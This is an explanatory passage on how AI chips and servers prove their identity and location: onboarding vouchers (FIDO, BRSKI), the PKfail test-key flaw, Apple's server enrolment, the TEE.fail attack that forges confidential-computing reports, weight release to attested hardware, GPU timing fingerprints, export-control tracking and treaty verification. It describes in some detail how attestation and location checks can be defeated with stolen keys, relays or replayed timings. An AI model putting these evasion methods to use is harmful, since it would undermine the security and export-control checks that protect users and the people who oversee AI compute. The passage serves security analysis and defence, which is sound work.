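SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry group DMTF, standardises the messages a device uses to present its certificates, answer a challenge and report its measurements. It can also set up an encrypted session in which the device signs its part of the key exchange, so the data goes to the holder of the certified key. On the H100, the driver and the chip use an SPDM session to agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

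Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity and measures its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project so that chip makers could build the same block into different products. A chip with this block derives its identity key from a secret in its fuses and sends the factory a certificate request. Outsiders can check the published design for mistakes, but they cannot tell from the design alone whether a given chip follows it.

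### From maker to distributor to hospital

A device certificate identifies a device's maker but not its owner, so a new server also needs a way to determine whose instructions to follow. Stajano and Anderson designed their thermometer to follow instructions from whoever reached it first. That is risky for a server that has passed through a distributor's warehouse, where someone else could reach it before the owner does. Two standards instead use signed vouchers to transfer the server to its owner. The vouchers cover the server as a whole, so the hospital still has to check its eight AI chips separately.

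FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) specifies a voucher that each seller signs over to the next buyer, much like an endorsed cheque. Let M be the maker, D the distributor and H the hospital:

1. At the factory, M stores the digest of its public key pk_M in the server and creates a voucher for it. In the protocol's predecessor, which Secure Device Onboard's *Detailed Protocol Description* sets out, the voucher's header includes the device's identifier, its model, pk_M and a digest of its certificate chain.
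2. M sells the server to D and adds an entry containing pk_D, signed with M's private key.
3. D sells it to H and adds an entry containing pk_H, signed with D's private key.
4. When a technician at the hospital first switches the server on, it asks a directory called a rendezvous server where to find its owner.
5. The hospital's system presents the voucher and proves that it holds the private key for pk_H. The server compares pk_M with the stored digest, uses pk_M to check the first entry, and uses pk_D to check the second.
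6. The server proves its own identity with its device key, and the hospital's system gives it new keys and settings.

Signing a voucher doesn't require opening the device's box. The voucher reaches the owner by a separate route from the device, according to the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards group. The technician who plugs in the server need not be trustworthy, because the server does not take instructions from whoever switches it on. A hospital group can keep its owner key at head office and authorise each site to set up its own servers.

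The voucher is less useful for showing the hospital that the server is genuine. A counterfeiter can build a server, store a digest of the counterfeiter's own key inside and write a matching voucher in which every signature is valid. The hospital will notice the fake only if it already knows the real maker's key, so it should get that key from somewhere other than the distributor.

The distributor could also sign two vouchers for the same server, one for the hospital and one for a thief. Both would be valid, and the server would accept control from whichever owner's system completed the process first. Signatures alone can't prevent this, because the server is switched off when the distributor signs.

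BRSKI, an internet standard also known as RFC 8995, avoids relying on the distributor's signature by asking the maker directly. The word "voucher" here means a statement from the maker's online service about which network a device should join:

1. The new server contacts the hospital's registrar, a program that decides which devices may join the network. It presents its 802.1AR certificate and accepts the registrar's certificate provisionally.
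2. It sends a signed request with its serial number and a nonce.
3. The registrar checks whether the hospital was expecting this device. It finds the address of the maker's service in the device's certificate and forwards the request.
4. The maker's service applies its own rules, which may include a look at the sales records. It logs the claim and signs a voucher that contains the hospital's trust anchor.
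5. The registrar examines the voucher and the log of earlier claims. If it finds nothing wrong, it passes the voucher to the server.
6. The server checks the voucher with a maker's key built in at the factory. It then accepts the hospital's trust anchor and can receive a local certificate.

| | FIDO Device Onboard | BRSKI |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the hospital | The distributor, by signing over the voucher | The maker's service |
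| What the distributor has to do | Keep a signing key and extend each voucher | Nothing, or report the sale to the maker |
| When the maker has to act | At manufacture and at the first sale | Normally whenever a device joins a new owner's network |
| What happens if the maker closes | Existing vouchers still work | Someone must take over its signing service, unless the owner already has long-lived vouchers |

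BRSKI gives the maker a good deal of power over resale. The maker can refuse a voucher for a stolen server, which helps the rightful owner. Pritikin and colleagues point out that the maker can also refuse one because it has ended support or because the previous owner did not pay an annual fee. They expect each maker to arrange for others to take over its keys if it goes out of business, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

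A hospital with an isolated network can get in advance a voucher that contains no nonce and may never expire. If the hospital later sells the server and someone resets it, the hospital could use the old voucher to take control of it again. The maker's log records that such a voucher exists, so a careful buyer would check the log first.

### Where BRSKI permits trust on first use

Pritikin and colleagues forbid a device from trusting the first registrar it finds over a network, but they allow trust on first use in three other places.

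A device may accept an owner without a voucher over a physical connection, such as a cable plugged into its console port. It may also have a mode that skips the voucher check once, for example when someone holds down a button during set-up. An attacker then needs physical access to the device.

The maker's service may also issue a voucher to the first registrar that asks, without checking who bought the device. Pritikin and colleagues expect this to be common, because it saves the maker from tracking every sale. If a thief at the distributor's warehouse claims the hospital's server before shipping it, the maker's log will have an entry for a machine that should be new, and the hospital's registrar can reject the server. The log is a weaker safeguard for second-hand equipment, because the buyer expects earlier entries and has to decide whether each is legitimate.

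Finally, the hospital may encounter a maker's key for the first time. Its registrar can prompt an employee to accept or reject the key, then store it if accepted. Pritikin and colleagues warn about names that look alike, such as dem0.example with a zero and demO.example with a capital O. Scanning the key from a code on the packaging is also trust on first use, since a counterfeiter can print a box with their own key on it.

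This last case is the most dangerous for the hospital because the device's certificate also contains the address of the maker's service. If the hospital accepts a counterfeiter's root key, it will ask the counterfeiter's service for a voucher and get a valid one. The same happens if someone steals the key a genuine maker uses to sign device certificates. Pritikin and colleagues doubt whether makers have enough financial incentive to guard such keys as carefully as web certificate authorities do.

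### Test keys in finished products

PKfail, a flaw that the security company Binarly disclosed in 2024, shows the risk of shipping a product without checking its key. It concerned the Platform Key of Secure Boot, the system that controls which software a computer may start. This key belongs to a computer's firmware and does not identify an individual chip, but manufacturers also install it during production.

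The firmware company American Megatrends International (AMI) gave its customers sample code that included a test key. AMI expected customers to replace the key before selling their products, and labels in the test certificates read "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Many customers shipped products with the test key anyway. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports that more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained an untrusted key, as did 8% of those from the most recent four years. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and covered almost 900 device models. These percentages are shares of the tens of thousands of images Binarly collected, not of computers in use.

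Someone, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, had also published the private half of one test key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The file was encrypted, but its password had only four characters, which allows at most 95⁴, or about 81 million, combinations of the characters on a standard keyboard. Anyone with the key and access to an affected computer could get past Secure Boot and run malicious software before the operating system started.

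The computers checked every signature correctly, but premise 3 failed because outsiders had the private key. Comparing Platform Keys across manufacturers before shipping would have caught the mistake, since unrelated manufacturers had no reason to use the same one. Dell had replaced the test key in some product lines but missed it in others, so knowing about the problem was not enough without checking every product.

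Owners can repair this flaw. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends firmware updates and points to a tool that replaces the test keys. A mistake in a chip's fuses is much harder to correct. Binarly (2025) describes a related Intel system in which manufacturers fuse the digest of a key into the hardware. This keeps attackers from replacing the key, but also makes it hard for a manufacturer to correct the mistake if it fuses the wrong one.

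### Apple's observed enrolment

Apple took far more care over Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes Apple's 2024 announcement of the process. Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. It inspects the server again on arrival at the data centre. Apple also said in the announcement that several of its teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's key only after these checks, and iPhones refuse to send requests to a server without one.

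A corrupt employee would therefore have to deceive the observer and colleagues who have different records. But Apple chose the observer and designed the checks. Apple also publishes reports from an independent auditor on whether its controls worked throughout the year. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means less than a guarantee, and examined the process rather than the circuits of every chip.

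Few other companies could copy this arrangement, because Apple designs the chips, runs the certificate authority and writes the iPhone software that checks the certificates, so it never has to hand a server to an outside party. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes what the company added when it began using NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so a genuine NVIDIA certificate is not enough for a server that is missing from the ledger. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's keys would still need another's. Apple was introducing these protections gradually during a preview that summer.

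### A certified key in altered silicon

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer known for taking apart and analysing electronics, makes the more basic objection that a certificate authenticates a key and not the silicon around it. If an attacker adds a tiny circuit that copies data out of the hospital's GPU but leaves the identity key alone, the chip will still sign the hospital's challenge, its certificates will be valid, and its firmware will match the reference measurements. Those measurements cover only software, and the suspect chip reports them itself.

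Premise 4, that the thing in use is the thing that was signed, is therefore much harder to establish for a chip than for a model. The maker's signature covers a public key and a serial number, not the billions of transistors the hospital uses. Even after a thorough inspection at the factory, someone could change the hardware in the months that follow, so Apple seals its servers and inspects them again on arrival.

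One reply to Huang is to inspect the silicon. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it, but this destroys the chip. Huang has worked on a method that leaves the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip if the packaging leaves it exposed. The images show the size and arrangement of large blocks, such as memories, but not individual transistors. They could reveal a missing block or a completely different chip, but probably not a small change to the logic. The inspector also needs to know what the chip should look like, and chip makers rarely publish that.

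Another reply is to destroy a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If an attacker has altered 10% of a large batch, a laboratory that takes apart 30 randomly chosen chips has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ chance, or about 96%, of finding at least one altered chip. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a change to the design or to a whole production run, but a poor one against an attacker who alters only the hospital's eight chips in a batch of 8,000. A laboratory that destroyed 80 chips at random would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of the eight. The hospital could take apart one of its own chips, but it would learn nothing certain about the other seven.

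The hospital can make targeting harder by buying from a distributor's general stock, so that nobody at the factory knows which server it will get. An attacker would then have to alter many machines, which checking a sample of them can detect, or intercept the server after the distributor has assigned it to the hospital.

Huang's objection is correct, but the certificate still makes fraud harder. Without it, a counterfeiter could relabel a cheaper chip and imitate a genuine chip's replies in software. The certificate forces the counterfeiter to obtain a genuine chip, a stolen key or help from inside the factory. This requirement is enough to stop most sellers of fake hardware, though probably not an intelligence agency with access to the assembly line.

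## Checking and tracking chips after they are sold

A chip's certificate describes the chip as it left the factory. The hospital may run its server for five years, sell it, or rent chips in someone else's data centre instead. A thief could later copy the private key out of a chip, which would break premise 3, that only the right party has used the key. Premise 4, that the thing in use is the thing that was signed, could also fail, because a report from a genuine chip doesn't show that the hospital's work runs on that chip. Governments that restrict chip exports also want to know which country a chip is in, which the certificate doesn't record.

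### A genuine report for unprotected work

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could copy the key its Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000. The team bought parts second-hand, spent less than $1,000, and judged that hobbyists could carry out the attack.

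The attack targeted the main processor, not the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on both, since the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine that runs on the main processor. With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could sign a report claiming that an ordinary program was running inside a confidential virtual machine. They then took a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as coming from their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection.

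Stealing Intel's key was enough because NVIDIA vouched only for the GPU, while Intel vouched for the environment around it. The GPU's signed report about itself was true, but the hospital's prompts would have gone somewhere else. Requiring signatures from two makers, as Apple does for some components, protects against the theft of one key only if both makers vouch for the same claim.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not fix the underlying weakness in existing processors.

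The makers' reply is consistent with their earlier documentation, but it doesn't help customers who bought the technology because they distrusted whoever runs the server. Chuang and colleagues found cryptocurrency networks that let any computer join from anywhere if it presented a trusted report. The attack matters little to a hospital with a server in its own locked room, but it matters a great deal if the hospital rents from an operator it has never heard of.

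### Why a stolen key leaves no trace in the signature

The inputs to Verify(pk, d, s) don't depend on where the private key was when it signed, so a thief with a copy of the key can produce signatures that pass just as the chip's own do, even on a fresh nonce.

Evidence that a key has been stolen has to come from outside the check itself. A service that handles many checks might notice the same key being used in two distant cities within the same second, or police might find a list of keys on a seized computer. The maker can then revoke the certificate, and checkers who consult the maker's list of revoked certificates will refuse it. If a thief copies a key on 1 March and the maker finds out on 1 May, every check of the copied key in those 61 days succeeds. A hospital on an isolated network that updates its copy of the maker's list once a month may accept the stolen key for another month.

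Revocation works well when a single key is stolen, but badly when the chip's design has a weakness. If the maker revokes only the keys it knows were stolen, an attacker can buy another server and extract its key. If the maker revokes the certificates of every affected processor, it also cuts off all the honest owners.

Checkers can reduce the risk by accepting fewer keys. Suppose a million servers have this weakness, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance that a thief has copied its key. On average, ten keys would be stolen, so a checker that accepts any processor with a valid certificate would almost certainly accept at least one stolen key. A checker that accepts only one particular processor in a locked room has a risk of 1 in 100,000. This is key pinning applied to hardware. Chuang and colleagues recommend a version in which users list the processors known to be in secure places. A looser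 version checks only that the machine is in a trusted cloud. Several cryptocurrency projects were introducing both.

Someone has to compile the list, and doing so is another registration. A hospital technician can read the key from a new server on the day it arrives and then lock the server room. But if a thief opened the server in a warehouse the week before and copied its key, the hospital will list a stolen key. If the hospital rents the server, it depends on the operator or an inspector to say which processors are in which locked room.

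### Releasing secret weights to approved hardware

Developers can use attestation to protect a model from the customer who runs it. Suppose Larkfield has a second model whose weights it keeps secret, and the hospital wants to run this model on its own server. Larkfield is now the checker, and the hospital is the party under suspicion. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a design for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE:

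1. Larkfield encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the hardware and software must meet.
2. A protected program on the hospital's server asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
3. The server's processor, and its GPU if Larkfield requires this, produce signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary encryption key.
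4. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, whether the makers have revoked anything, and whether the evidence is fresh.
5. If everything meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Larkfield can withdraw access later, but this only stops future releases. If the hospital had forged the evidence in step 3, it could already have saved an unencrypted copy of the weights, which Larkfield could not take back. One stolen processor key that met Larkfield's conditions would be enough to forge the evidence. A $1,000 attack is a serious threat when the weights are worth millions of dollars. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE refers users to research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

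OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public evidence is more limited. The public test suite has 91 cases, all of which pass, but they use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as a single ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The tests therefore show that the code follows its own rules when given the inputs it expects. They do not test premises 2, 3 and 4, because they use no real maker's key and no real chip. A developer would have to repeat the exchange on the machines it plans to approve.

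### Recognising a rented GPU by its memory timings

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer models, offer customers no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) proposes a method for recognising such a GPU without a key from its maker.

A GPU contains many processing units, 170 of them in NVIDIA's RTX 5090, and the time a unit needs to read from memory depends on where it sits on the chip. The customer runs a small program that makes the units take turns reading from chosen places in memory and counts the clock cycles. This produces a table, F(s, p), with one timing for each unit s and memory location p. The customer stores a summary of the table, along with hashes of the program and its settings. At the next rental, the customer measures again and compares the result with the stored summary.

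The table was very stable when the researchers ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. A unit's timing typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average read, and every later table had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. In another test, a program using only the pattern of timings assigned every unit from two GPUs to the correct GPU.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and the customer could have told them apart by counting their processing units (170 and 188). It is harder to detect a provider that swaps one RTX 5090 for another. Alpay and Alpay did not test this case and rely on earlier research for it.

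Read timings can also expose the wrong type of GPU. NVIDIA's B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and a read that crossed the join took 308 cycles instead of 278. The H200 had a similar gap of 31 cycles between two halves of its cache, and the much older V100 had none. A customer who paid for a B200 but was given a V100 could therefore detect the substitution on the first day, without any earlier measurement.

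Recognising an individual GPU requires an earlier measurement of it, so the method is a hardware form of trust on first use. If the provider supplies the wrong RTX 5090 at the start, the customer stores that GPU's timings and every later check succeeds. Repeated contacts helped SSH users because an attacker might be absent from some of them. Here the possible attacker is the provider, which is present at every contact, so q in the first-contact formula is 1.

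The timings also lack the protection of a private key, which an SSH server must use to sign fresh data. A provider that controls the computer could record the timings from one GPU and return them, with a little noise added, while running the customer's work on another. Alpay and Alpay include replayed evidence among the threats, but their experiments compare only honest measurements and do not test forgery. They consider attestation by the maker stronger wherever it is available.

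### How a reply limits the distance

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method through Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

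d = v·t / 2.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre:

| Round trip | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. The vacuum column is safer to use because an operator could set up radio links, which are faster than fibre. The formula also counts the chip's signing time as travel time. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the formula can only place the chip within 600 kilometres of the landmark, even if both are in the same room.

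According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method with H100 chips. The most detailed accuracy figures come from Alpay and Alpay, who timed ordinary network replies without a signature from the chip. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world:

| Rented machine | Nearest useful landmark puts it within | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites ruled out |
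| V100 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites ruled out |

In an earlier attempt, the researchers measured from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks. The tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres, and they could not rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on having a landmark nearby, but also on the landmarks' records. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a physically impossible round-trip time for its registered position, and the researchers discarded it. They used the speed of light in fibre throughout, and using its speed in a vacuum would increase the 79 kilometres to about 118.

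Timings of this kind locate whichever computer answers at the network address. A provider could put a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the landmarks and keep the GPU in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory timings prevent this because a substitute GPU would not reproduce them. But the two measurements are separate, and hashing them into one certificate doesn't prove that they came from the same machine. A signed reply is stronger evidence. If the key exists only inside the chip, a relay in Kuala Lumpur has to wait for the distant chip to sign, and the delay shows up in the timing. But a thief who has copied the key can use a laptop beside the landmark to answer in a millisecond for a chip anywhere in the world, so location checks depend on premise 3.

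An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than is physically possible, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a nearby chip may be on a congested network. A missing reply shows even less, since the chip may be broken, in storage, on a hospital network with no internet connection, or in a country where it isn't allowed.

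Suppose a government tracks 10,000 chips, smugglers take 50, and 200 others are out of service on a given day. Of the 250 chips that don't respond, 20% are smuggled. The government could ask the owners to show all 250 to an inspector, and any owner who couldn't would have to explain why. This requires a register of which chips should respond and who owns them, so the inspectors would again rely on records made at the time of sale.

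### Labels and keys in a smuggling case

Early in 2026, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert around $2.5 billion worth of servers with NVIDIA chips to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and that the real hardware travelled on after inspections. Even as allegations, these illustrate what checking a chip's key could add to an inspection of labels.

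| What the inspector wants to know | From the label and papers | From the chip's key |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real chip inside? | No, because a dummy can carry any label | Yes, if the chip signs a fresh challenge |
| Which chip is it? | Only if nobody has swapped the label | Yes, unless someone has copied the key |
| Who bought it? | Whatever the papers claim | Only from a record that links the key to a sale |
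| Will it still be here next week? | No | No, but the inspector can ask again remotely |

Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, and that the importing company then disappears. Anyone with a printer can copy a serial number onto a dummy, which will pass an inspection that only counts boxes. The dummy could not sign a challenge with a certified key. If it hid a small computer that forwarded the challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, an inspector in Kuala Lumpur could plug a laptop directly into the server and detect the forwarding by timing the answer, which would take at least 17 milliseconds longer.

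A valid key does not show that a chip is where it should be. A smuggled chip is still genuine, so it passes NVIDIA's ordinary check in Shanghai as easily as in Malaysia. To track chips by their keys, someone must record which key went to which buyer and site. An investigator who gains access to a server in Shanghai could then trace it to its first sale, regardless of its label.

Such records are incomplete. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, who build them into larger systems and sell those to data centres. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports him saying that NVIDIA has very little visibility after the first sale. He also said that NVIDIA had suspended shipments to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, after NVIDIA staff were not allowed to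 open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia. Megaspeed, which the US and Singapore have been investigating over suspected diversion, denies wrongdoing. In another case, journalists found servers with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

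### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software could supply some of the missing records. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the temperature, power use and faults of GPUs in data centres. The company stressed that customers would install the software themselves, that it could read data but not change a GPU's settings, and that NVIDIA's GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

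The software also checks each GPU's identity. Every day, or on request, a program on each server sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Tom's Hardware, the software estimates a GPU's location from network delays and data from the machine.

At first, NVIDIA required the tool only for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become its official partners. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the products are still there. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool's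 records go into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

The coverage has large gaps. NVIDIA says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but the company runs several hundred thousand in its own cloud alone. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers. A company that buys GPUs for its own use is not a neocloud, and a shell company set up to resell servers has no reason to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it.

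The tool also treats chip generations differently. NVIDIA supports attestation in it for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200:

| Generation | Monitored | Attested |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

An auditor checking a Hopper chip has only the reports from software on the customer's own server. The H100, a Hopper chip, can sign reports about itself in confidential computing mode, so this limitation comes from the service rather than the chip.

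Even a perfect location record would miss customers who use chips from abroad. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia, the chip stays in its rack and correctly passes the location check. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access. Martin reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a US reseller with an office in Malaysia, told him that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced a new layer of compliance. His company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

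### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, that version would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips and to study further safeguards. Chip makers would have to report credible information about diversion.

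By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final text that the two chambers were negotiating. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed that text, so the act was not yet law. Maggie Eastland reports that the act had changed little and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

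Eastland says the act would require exported chips to have either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory that can prevent diversion. If the Commerce Department accepts an inventory system that scans serial numbers, smugglers could defeat it by swapping labels. If it instead requires chips to send signed replies to nearby landmarks, smugglers would need to steal keys, find an excuse for chips that don't reply, or leave the chips where they are.

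Support for tracking comes from both parties. Scott said at the hearing that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants every chip that leaves the country to have a tag showing where it goes. NVIDIA has moved towards their position. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, and an industry group that includes NVIDIA called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. By late 2026 NVIDIA was requiring chip tracking for some customers and presenting its software as a remedy for smuggling.

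In August 2025, NVIDIA said that its chips don't have kill switches, which would allow them to be shut down remotely, and that no law should require them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A few days earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Unlike the senators, the regulator worries that a feature that lets the US government find a chip in China might also let it disable the chip.

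### Who should hold the root key

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's confidential computing and any location check that uses its GPUs' signatures all depend on one root key, which NVIDIA controls. This is reasonable for the hospital, because it already trusts NVIDIA to have built the chip, and a dishonest chip maker could deceive it in simpler ways than forging certificates. Two rival governments would find the arrangement much harder to accept. NVIDIA could certify keys for chips that don't exist, so that a data centre appears to hold 10,000 chips while the real ones work elsewhere. The US government might order NVIDIA to do this, or a spy might steal the key.

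NVIDIA could also revoke genuine certificates. This would not be the kind of kill switch NVIDIA rejects, because a chip without a valid certificate still runs ordinary software. But the chip could no longer receive model weights from developers who release them only to attested chips, as in OPAQUE's design. The root key holder's power over chips it has already sold therefore grows as software depends more on attestation.

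Governments could divide this power in several ways:

| Who signs certificates | Who could certify a false chip | Who could refuse a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | The maker, or whoever coerces or robs it | The same |
| One government | That government | The same |
| Two rival governments, both of which must sign | Only the two together | Either |
| Each government, for its own use | Each, but it would deceive only itself | Each, for its own checks |

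With joint signing, neither side could forge a certificate alone, but both would still depend on the factory. The governments would sign certificates for public keys that the maker sends them, and without inspectors on the production line they couldn't tell a key inside a chip from one on a laptop. Either side could also delay the other's purchases by refusing to sign. In the last arrangement, inspectors from each government would visit a data centre, challenge the chips in their racks and record the keys. They would no longer need the maker's certificate to identify the chips, but they would still have to trust the maker's hardware to keep the keys secret.

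*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, describes six methods states could use to check each other's large-scale AI work. One method uses features built into the chips. These features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for them. Two other methods use devices outside the chips. One type would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator has declared, and the other would measure things such as power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

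Separate devices have a practical advantage in a dispute over root keys because neither government has to rely on the maker of the AI chips. The two governments could examine the devices before installing them and register the devices' keys together in person. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips. Operators could still run undeclared chips in an undisclosed building, which is one reason to use several methods at once.

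Baker and colleagues also advise caution about any mechanism that can both check compliance and punish violations. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action, much as Sigstore requires three of its five keyholders to approve a new root. A state is more likely to accept a device that reports on its data centre if no single rival can use it to switch the data centre off. Most of this technology is immature. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress, and they regard whistleblower programmes as closer to ready.
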